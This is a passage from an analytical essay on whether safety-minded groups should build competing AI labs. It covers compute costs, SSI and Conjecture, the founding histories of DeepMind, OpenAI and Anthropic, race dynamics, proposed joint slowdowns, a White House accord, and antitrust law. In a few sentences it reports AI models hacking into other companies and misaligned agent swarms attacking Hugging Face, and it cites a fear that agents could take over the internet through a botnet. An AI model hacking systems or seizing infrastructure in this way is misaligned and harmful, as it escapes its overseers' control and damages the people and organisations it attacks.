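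A new developer could rent a site instead of buying one. Suppose it rents a one-gigawatt site for three months to train one model, and the equipment lasts five years. Its share of the building cost would be a twentieth, or about $2.5 billion, excluding electricity and staff. It would also need computing power for preliminary experiments, failed runs and testing the finished model. Smaller runs cost less, but a developer that always trains smaller models than its rivals needs some other advantage to overtake them.

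Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, sometimes helps start-ups get this capacity. It has invested in Thinking Machines and agreed to provide it with at least a gigawatt of its newest systems, mainly for training. So a well-connected founder can start a frontier developer without having $50 billion, but the company would then depend on a chipmaker that also supplies its competitors.

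Staffing is another barrier. In November 2026 alone, Anthropic moved about five times as many people to safety work as MIRI had on its whole research team in 2020.

### Safe Superintelligence and Conjecture

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) that June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI is the closest of any well-funded attempt to the original plan. Fortune (2024) reported that the founders promised to build only safe superintelligence, with "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles".

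SSI has raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). It raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. The largest investment came from Nvidia in July 2026 and was worth $5 billion, according to Reuters, cited in Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). By 25 November 2026 SSI had released no model, product or paper.

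At $50 billion a gigawatt, all the money SSI has raised would build about a sixth of a gigawatt. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have a quarter of a gigawatt in 2028 and reach the level of a frontier model around June 2030. These are one forecaster's guesses about a very secretive company. If they are roughly right, SSI will reach that level well after the labs it would need to beat, unless those labs slow down.

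Conjecture tried something more modest. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in London in 2022. Leahy and Black had helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained language models and gave them away, but Conjecture's policy was to keep dangerous research private. The company later proposed "cognitive emulation", which means building AI that reasons in steps people can follow and keeping its abilities within known limits. This resembles MIRI's wish for a system whose developers understand every part, but Conjecture was willing to use existing language models as components.

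Conjecture raised millions from investors, compared with SSI's billions, and began developing commercial products early on, including a transcription tool. It has not become a frontier developer. Leahy has put much of his effort into campaigning publicly against the race to superintelligence. Like MIRI, he turned towards public advocacy after trying to solve alignment in-house.

The two companies' different circumstances make it hard to say which plan was better. Sutskever could raise billions without a product because he had helped make several of the most important discoveries in modern AI. Very few people who worry about alignment have that kind of reputation, and an organisation without such a founder should expect finances more like Conjecture's.

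### Investors, leaks and outside checks

Investors eventually want their money back, so a company usually has to sell something. SSI shows that some investors will wait more than two years for a famous founder. But according to FutureSearch, Sutskever has softened his position on releases, and said in an interview that even a company aiming straight for superintelligence would release its work gradually. Gradual release makes sense for safety because people can learn from weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. It would also suit investors, so outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason mattered more.

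SSI's suppliers may have more influence than its customers would. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* reports that Google has invested in SSI and supplied it with many AI chips. If SSI ever took the lead and wanted to use that lead to make other labs stop, it might depend for computing power on Google, which owns DeepMind. A competitor in this position fails the first test on Yudkowsky's list, whatever its founders believe.

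Secrets are also hard to keep. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, and after SSI refused, Gross left to join Meta's own superintelligence lab. Nothing public suggests that he disclosed anything confidential, but he can't forget which lines of research looked promising. Even the news that a secret method works can help rivals, because they then know the search is worth funding.

Nvidia's investment could spread SSI's ideas in another way. Nvidia and SSI jointly announced that they would work together on Nvidia's current and future computing systems, drawing on SSI's "unique insights into the future of AI" (Nvidia, 2026). If those insights produce better chips, Nvidia will presumably sell the chips to SSI's rivals too. This could speed up the whole industry even if SSI never publishes a paper.

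Secrecy also stops other people from finding mistakes. The announcement describes SSI's research as a route to "robustly aligned" AI, but nobody outside SSI can check this. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that even SSI's investors had seen little of the research. MIRI at least acknowledged the problem in 2018, when it said that others would have to judge its progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them.

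A competitor can keep its methods from rivals and still show them to some independent experts. Nvidia got what the announcement calls "rare access" to SSI's research before investing, so SSI can show its work to outsiders when it wants to. It could offer similar access to a few alignment researchers under a strict confidentiality agreement and let them publish their conclusions about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic already do a limited version of this. A founder who asks for the public's trust but refuses any such arrangement is asking for more trust than the labs the founder set out to improve on.

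### Whether a new idea could lower the cost

Supporters of the plan can reasonably reply that the figures above are the cost of doing what everyone else does, and that a better method might need far less computing power. AI has advanced through ideas as well as spending, and Sutskever contributed to several of those ideas. The Singularity Institute had the same hope in its first years, when it thought that a better understanding of seed AI might make the project feasible for a small private team.

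But a new method doesn't necessarily remove the need for money, because a good method usually gives better results with more computing power. When SSI announced Nvidia's investment, Sutskever, the most prominent believer in a new approach, said that the company had research "worthy of scaling up", and the deal was meant to increase its computing power about tenfold.

Rivals can also use the idea if they learn about it. Suppose a discovery cuts the cost of a $2.5 billion training run to $250 million. SSI could then afford many such runs, but Google could use the same discovery on a much larger scale. The small group stays ahead only while it keeps the secret. In that time it has to train the system, make sure it is aligned and use it to make everyone safer, while resisting the temptation to skip the alignment work.

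AI that helps with research could, in principle, let a team of 50 do the work of thousands. For now it probably favours the large labs, which can use their strongest models before anyone else and have more chips to run them on. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a newcomer has to catch up with rivals that are speeding up.

The reply is more convincing for a discovery that makes AI safer without making it more capable, like interval arithmetic in MIRI's comparison. A small group could find one without a gigawatt of computing power, and would lose nothing by giving it to every lab. The group would still have to persuade the labs to use it, but wouldn't have to win a race.

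## Labs founded to be the safer competitor

People who took the dangers of AI seriously founded DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and all three have reached the front of the field. Their history is the best evidence about competing, although nobody can know how AI would have developed without them. MIRI never built its seed AI and SSI has yet to release anything, so neither shows what happens when a safety-minded competitor reaches the front.

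### DeepMind and Shane Legg

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, he said human extinction would probably happen eventually and technology would likely play a part. He called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. The same year, he estimated a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028.

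Legg told TIME that he would often bring up how soon AGI might arrive, and the risks it could pose, to find out who was comfortable thinking beyond the technology of the day. Many people found the subject "completely bonkers".

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed in 2022 at why people with these fears would build AGI. He suggested that DeepMind had hoped to gather the best researchers in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could then check their work at leisure instead of racing. Hassabis has said he always imagined pausing as superintelligence came close, so that leading mathematicians could analyse the systems in detail. Legg's earlier proposal for a parent organisation backing several AGI teams fits the same idea. But this plan works only while nobody else is close behind, and DeepMind's success soon gave others a reason to catch up.

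### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court documents and messages that OpenAI published.

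Altman had reached the same conclusion as the people in Taylor's story, in much the same way. He did not mention trying to persuade Google, which had owned DeepMind for more than a year.

Safety was part of the plan from the start. In June Altman proposed a lab in which it would be a "first-class requirement", with a foundation owning the technology and five people deciding how to use it. In October he suggested a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In November he wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. These rules all applied to releasing AI rather than training it.

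Musk worried at least as much about who would control AGI as about whether it could be controlled. He suggested naming the lab "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Concern about who controls AGI is a different motive from wanting to solve alignment. A lab that exists to keep AGI out of one company's hands has to keep up with that company, even if it hasn't learned how to make AGI safe.

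OpenAI was competing for staff before it was publicly announced. On the morning of the announcement in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI, and proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing a commitment of $1 billion, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending.

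One correspondent warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Sutskever replied to Musk and the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk also seems to have had some doubts. When he asked Nvidia's chief executive for an early supercomputer in April 2016, he described OpenAI's goal as safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

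### How competition changed OpenAI

In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the smallest computer cluster a lab could compete with had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI, and did not include alignment research. OpenAI had to have the best AI results each year, increase its specialised chips from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, and secure an overwhelming hardware advantage.

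OpenAI's founders then discussed turning it into a company that could raise more money, but fell out over control. Musk wanted initial control. Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that the goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, which they all feared Hassabis might create, so it made no sense to build a structure that would let Musk create one. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk told them to either do something on their own or stay with the non-profit, and left the board in February 2018.

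Shortly before he left, Musk had told the others that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" compared with Google. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired for Tesla, wrote to him that a lab that cannot seriously compete but keeps publishing its research may be making things worse, because Google can copy each advance and use it at a much larger scale. An alignment organisation that plans to compete on a small budget should take this seriously, because it could speed up the leaders without overtaking anyone.

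To raise money, OpenAI set up a capped-profit company in 2019 and took investment from Microsoft. In October 2020, Altman told Musk that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars, and that getting them from Microsoft required the least compromise. OpenAI later dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

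In about four years, OpenAI went from a charity that boasted of having no financial obligations to a company with a large investor. Greed could explain part of this, but the founders' emails suggest that they would have faced most of the financial pressure anyway, because they had set out to be a counterweight to Google and the cost of doing so kept rising.

Musk sued, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury deliberated for two hours and rejected his claims because he had filed them too late, and the judge agreed. Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its original promises. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Miami Herald.

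The court did not settle anyone's motives either. The Information reported that the judge stopped both sides from detailing the dangers of AGI, telling the jury that this was not a trial about AI safety. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, used his questions to imply that Musk's safety concerns grew whenever somebody else was in charge. The emails are still better evidence than press releases because the founders were mostly writing to each other in private, although opposing lawyers selected many of them to win a case.

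### Anthropic and the people who left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. They said they were concerned about safety. A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima reports that they had also quarrelled over power and credit. Several of them had worked on GPT-3, which was OpenAI's largest language model at the time and the kind of system that worried them.

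Amodei said in November 2026 that he had moved from biology to AI in 2014, hoping to speed up medical research, and that the lack of easy answers about the risks made him question whether he should work in the field at all. He came to think that the size of the risk depended on how developers trained, tested and held back their models, and that a company that made these choices well could therefore make the total risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist.

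This is the right test for a safety-minded competitor, and Amodei deserves credit for stating it. But he wrote the essay five years after Anthropic's founding, while running a company worth about a trillion dollars. It is therefore weaker evidence of what Anthropic's founders thought in 2021 than the emails are of what OpenAI's founders thought.

Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not trust DeepMind's owner or its leader, and Amodei's group started Anthropic because they had lost trust in OpenAI. Musk founded another competitor, xAI, in 2023, and Sutskever founded SSI a year later. Anyone convinced by the argument for a safer competitor can use it again to justify competing with the previous one. The number of labs therefore grows, and keeping the best researchers in one careful organisation, as DeepMind presumably hoped to do, becomes harder.

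### The race to the top

Under Anthropic's "race to the top" theory, a successful, careful lab can improve its rivals by showing that responsible practices are possible, and the market then pushes other labs to adopt them. Amodei explicitly distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which was closer to MIRI's plan.

Amodei describes several ways the influence spreads. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can use, and detailed analyses of risks that help the public and governments oversee the industry. Good practices also attract good researchers. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have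 a similar effect.

Researchers are scarce enough for this to be plausible. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, so they may name a practice they think it wants to hear about, which would give rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits. He still likes the arrangement overall and thinks its effects are usually good.

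Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the race-to-the-top theory. A leading company can pull others upward more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

### Safety practices that rivals adopted

Amodei's essay does not list any practices that spread this way. Going by the dates below, each practice could have spread by imitation, but each also had another likely source.

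| Practice | Anthropic | Rivals | Why it might have spread anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards | September 2023 | OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 | METR was promoting the idea, and the UK government asked labs for their safety policies before a summit in November 2023 |
| Training a chatbot to follow written principles | December 2022 | OpenAI published a specification for its models' behaviour in May 2024 | DeepMind had described a chatbot trained on written rules in September 2022 |
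| Sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding recognisable concepts inside a model | October 2023 | OpenAI in June 2024, Google DeepMind in July 2024 | An independent group had published similar work a month before Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised in September 2026 | OpenAI made the same promise within days and named its assessors in November | OpenAI was already under pressure after its models hacked into other companies |

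The published policies are probably the strongest argument for Anthropic. OpenAI followed within three months, and all three companies' policies have the same basic design, in which tests for particular dangers trigger particular protections. Without Anthropic, the British request would still have produced policies of some kind, but perhaps vaguer ones, since the labs might have had no working example to copy.

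The practice of embedding evaluators spread fastest. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Altman promptly supported Amodei's September essay. But OpenAI then gave its assessors much less access than METR has at Anthropic. A rival can adopt a practice in name and get much of the credit for it while leaving out the demanding part.

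Rivals generally seem more likely to copy safety measures that cost little. Publishing a policy or a research tool costs a large company very little. Pausing costs a lot, and there is less evidence that rivals copy it. OpenAI announced its August 2026 slowdown before Anthropic disclosed its own pauses, so the slowdown was not a response to that disclosure. It is too early to say whether rivals will match Anthropic's delay to its next big training run.

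Bad practices may spread as well. By April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework included an exception for competing with less careful rivals, and ten months later Anthropic withdrew its own commitment to pause for a similar reason. A company that watches its competitors for good ideas will also notice when they drop commitments, though Anthropic may have reached its decision independently.

### Evidence that the new labs sped up the race

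The clearest evidence of acceleration is OpenAI's response to a chatbot that Anthropic had not released. In late 2022 OpenAI learned that Anthropic was working on the chatbot. Altman immediately told staff to fast-track a competitor, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later, according to four people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, which carries a Reuters story, reports these details. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly without the two companies' rivalry.

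Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. If Reuters' sources are right, the rumour of a chatbot sped up the race more than this restraint slowed it. Rivals react to what they think a competitor might do next, which it can't fully control by being careful about releases.

ChatGPT changed the behaviour of much larger companies. Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion. Google announced a rival chatbot in February and merged its two AI labs in April. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March.

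Some of this would have happened without OpenAI. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 without releasing it. Other companies could read the same papers and buy the same chips. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, months before ChatGPT appeared, so its rush because of Anthropic probably brought the launch forward by only weeks or months. OpenAI's existence probably mattered more than the rush, because Google had the technology but also had a profitable search business to protect, and it had chosen to wait.

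Claude's later successes had a similar, smaller effect. In February 2025, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which writes and runs software from a programmer's instructions. OpenAI released a comparable tool in April and Google in June. Start-ups were already selling AI programmers by then, so Anthropic probably affected the timing and form of these products more than whether they appeared. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa (Daily Sabah). Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, likewise blames the split between the two companies for something like a race towards ever more powerful models.

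The two labs have also grown enormously. In July 2017 Sutskever thought that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. By late November 2026 Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, had committed $895 billion to computing, more than OpenAI's $750 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Much of that money will go on running models for customers, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Sutskever's.

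Anthropic has also sold shares to the public, which puts pressure on other labs. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap", meaning it may have to raise money at a lower valuation than before. A company in that position will find it harder to justify a long safety pause to its investors.

Safety research itself has sometimes sped up the field. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Amodei, published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Their method trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, without anyone having to specify a precise goal. This alignment research was a fairly successful example of two labs working together. OpenAI later used a version of the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Because the method makes products better, somebody would probably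 have found it eventually, and it was never going to remain purely a safety measure.

OpenAI's defence of early releases partly answers the charge that they accelerate AI development. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) argues that society needs to contend with each level of AI capability in turn, and that this takes time. He recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights in 2019, a worry that now looks misplaced, and says the experience led the company to adopt gradual release. ChatGPT did make millions of people, and many governments, pay attention to AI while it was still fairly weak. Whether early release was worth it depends on how much of the warning time people used and how much the race between developers shortened it.

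### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter, which dates from April 2018 according to Willison (2026), expressed concern about late-stage AGI development becoming a race without time for safety precautions. In response, it said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

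This promise was unusual and sensible. A lab has less reason to cut corners to stay ahead if it believes a rival that falls behind will help it at the end. But the promise left OpenAI to decide which projects were value-aligned, which were close to AGI, and whether OpenAI was closer. Two labs a few months apart can each believe they are ahead, in which case neither has to help the other.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever used the clause. The closest it came to an occasion for using it was in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman, when OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger that might have put Amodei in charge of both. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever later testified that Anthropic was at first excited by the idea. But the talks arose from OpenAI's leadership crisis, not from a finding that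 Anthropic was close to AGI, and the companies stayed separate.

The clause's present status is unclear. Not For Private Gain, a campaign about OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, appears to list it among the commitments that survived. But the principles Altman published in April 2026 omit it, and say only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The old charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in August.

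Altman had also moved away from the idea behind the clause. In a blog post that April, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was for nobody to have the ring. Musk had used the same image against DeepMind in 2015. If no project can be trusted with AGI, there is none that OpenAI should stop competing with and start assisting.

Some people doubted the promise earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, said in a court declaration that Altman was probably not sincere about the charter. But the clause would be hard to use even if the promise was sincere. By Parekh's count, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $70 billion a year by late 2026, and its staff and investors had bought into a company they expected to win.

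Even much smaller kinds of assistance have proved difficult. Before the hacking incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage. In September, OpenAI's head of global policy said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, so the rivalry doesn't rule out all cooperation.

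In October Altman told employees about three proposals that people in the industry had discussed for developing AI safely (The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*). One was to merge OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026). A merger would go further than the clause did. In another, the first company to build AI that improves itself would use the money it earned to melt everyone else's chips, which is close to the last step of MIRI's 2017 plan. Altman did not announce that OpenAI would pursue any of these proposals.

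### Scott Alexander's and Zvi Mowshowitz's criticisms

In 2022 Alexander compared the AI safety movement to environmentalists who go to the same parties as oil executives and sometimes start oil companies. He observed that safety advocates had founded the best AI companies, for safety reasons. He argued that DeepMind could say it had hoped to avoid a race, but that OpenAI could not, because its creation probably started one. He expected Anthropic to end up building what it warned about, if it hadn't already begun to.

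Alexander nevertheless thought that the movement should stay on good terms with the labs. A campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to those that respond to criticism, and give others the lead. He asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to build it in 2044. He had made up the dates, and added that a thirty-year gap might change the answer. The friendly labs also funded real safety research and gave researchers access to their models.

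This is a reason to prefer that careful labs lead once a race exists. It is a much weaker reason to found another lab, because a new lab may speed up the whole race. If OpenAI's arrival meant that somebody would build superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2050, the benefit of OpenAI being more careful than Facebook would have to make up for ten lost years of alignment research.

In December 2026, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top as well, and that it draws others into both races. He considers this a poor bargain because he thinks Anthropic's best practices, the "top" of that second race, are "woefully inadequate". Someone who thinks those practices would make superintelligence safe could accept the bargain. Amodei accepts that a company can raise standards from second place, so Anthropic doesn't strictly need to lead to have influence.

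Amodei's essay came out two days before that criticism but answers some of it. He says that a lab in second place has less influence, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to act on its mission. He believes its record supports the strategy, despite many mistakes. He also worries that other countries will build powerful AI first, so in his view the race would continue without Anthropic.

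The claim about sacrifices is only partly convincing. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't see. Amodei's point about other countries is a good argument against one company stopping permanently, but is less relevant to whether that company should be first or a few months behind.

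Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree more deeply about alignment itself. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and on that view every good practice that spreads to a rival reduces the risk somewhat. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but does not expect the same methods to be enough for superintelligence. The history of the three labs can't show which of them is right, because it covers only models that people have so far been able to correct or switch off.

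Another lab founded to be safer would be harder to justify than Anthropic was in 2021, when no leading lab had a public policy on dangerous capabilities and Anthropic could set an example. A new lab would have to find a practice that Anthropic isn't already demonstrating, while competing with existing labs for chips and researchers.

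## Slowing all the labs together

Persuading one lab to stop, or founding a safer one, does not stop the other labs. A lab's leaders may accept the arguments for a pause and still refuse to pause alone, because they expect rivals to take their customers and staff and build the dangerous system anyway. Some organisations therefore seek a joint slowdown, in which several developers each agree to slow down if the others do.

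How hard it is to slow all the labs together depends on whether each lab would slow down if it knew its rivals had. Suppose a lab has one rival and values the outcomes at 10 if both slow down, 7 if it races while the rival slows down, 4 if both race, and 1 if it slows down alone. If p is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 10p + 1(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p). Slowing down is therefore better whenever p is above one half. Such a lab needs assurance that its rival will slow down, which inspections could provide.

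But suppose racing ahead of a slower rival is worth 12, because the winner would gain a lot of money or power. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, and the lab will slow down only if racing carries a penalty. Extra rivals also make reassurance harder. A lab that thinks each of four rivals is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, should put the chance that all four do so at about 66%.

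Several lab leaders talk as if they would slow down if they were assured that the other labs would too. Such statements don't show that they would, since a leader who planned to cheat would say the same things.

### What the leaders offered

At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought so. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes his 14 July proposal for a US-led standards body, paid for by the labs, that would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous.

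Hassabis took the idea from FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. FINRA can discipline brokers because the law generally requires them to belong to it. An AI standards body would need similar backing from Congress, or a lab that disliked a ruling could leave. The companies it was meant to restrain would also fund it. Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind about three weeks later, so he can't commit Google to obeying such a body.

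Amodei published a more detailed plan on 12 September, in the essay that also promised embedded evaluators. It has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators continuing access. Anthropic would do this alone, and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
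3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying that anyone keeps to it.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those dangers. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from models, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

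*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that other leaders endorsed the essay the day it was published. Amodei published it at 10 a.m. Washington time, and an hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

None of these messages included a date, an amount or a condition that would trigger a slowdown. By signing an open letter in 2023, Musk had also asked for a six-month pause on training models stronger than GPT-4, and he founded xAI the same year. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

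Altman gave up the chance to sell OpenAI shares to the public in 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors later that month, so it still had other ways to raise money.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the employees' statement in July, so the company's leaders did not all agree. If the other developers' leaders will slow down only when everyone does, Zuckerberg's refusal alone could release them all from their offers.

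David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the plan was "an election-season psyop" or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition.

He had a point, because no law stops a company from slowing its own training, and a company that gives something up by doing so offers its rivals much better evidence of its sincerity than an essay can. But a lab can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still have good reasons not to go first. In the first example above, the lab does best if the labs slow down together and worst if it slows down alone. OpenAI's halt in late September and Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run partly met the dare, though both were far shorter than the year or two Amodei had in mind.

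### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The terms fit on one page.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, goes through in turn:

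1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

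The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. One sentence leaves room for legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

These terms provide for checks on a company's work but don't slow it down. The four layers include no cap on training, no level of danger at which a company must stop and no penalty. An auditor could find that all of a company's controls worked even if the company was training new models as fast as it could. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also planned to appoint an overseer and a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise.

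Zuckerberg and Pichai, who had not signed the September statements, did sign the accord, probably because it was much less demanding. Pichai can commit Google in a way that Hassabis can't. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

In October, Altman described three proposals to OpenAI's staff. Two of them, merging the leading labs and destroying rivals' chips, would end the competition rather than slow it. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to pace its own technology, and even harder to get every frontier developer to agree on how to pace theirs together.

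By early December, no binding agreement committed the leading labs to slow down together. Amodei was still setting out principles for a law on 30 November. AFP's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) had pointed out in September that competition between the companies, the US government's reluctance and geopolitics all stood in the way.

### Competition law

American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks much like a cartel. Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down and hoped rivals would follow. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* warned that an industry-wide deal could face antitrust challenges. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

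A good motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an American engineers' society told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The court ruled that competitors can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Labs that agreed to slow down together would have to argue more or less the same thing.

Congress could remove the antitrust risk by exempting a particular agreement, or by setting the same limits for every developer so that they don't need an agreement. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor some voluntary agreements between companies, and gives participants that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. Nobody has tested whether it would cover a slowdown in AI. Trump's signature on the accord doesn't provide this protection by itself.

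Without any new law, each lab could slow down on its own after seeing a rival do so. This is legal if the labs haven't agreed to it, but any of them could speed up again without breaking a promise.

A safety agreement could cause some of the harms that competition law is meant to prevent, since established labs might use it to shut out newcomers or keep prices high. An exemption from that law would be easier to defend if it covered only specified training runs, expired unless Congress renewed it, and left outsiders free to challenge it.

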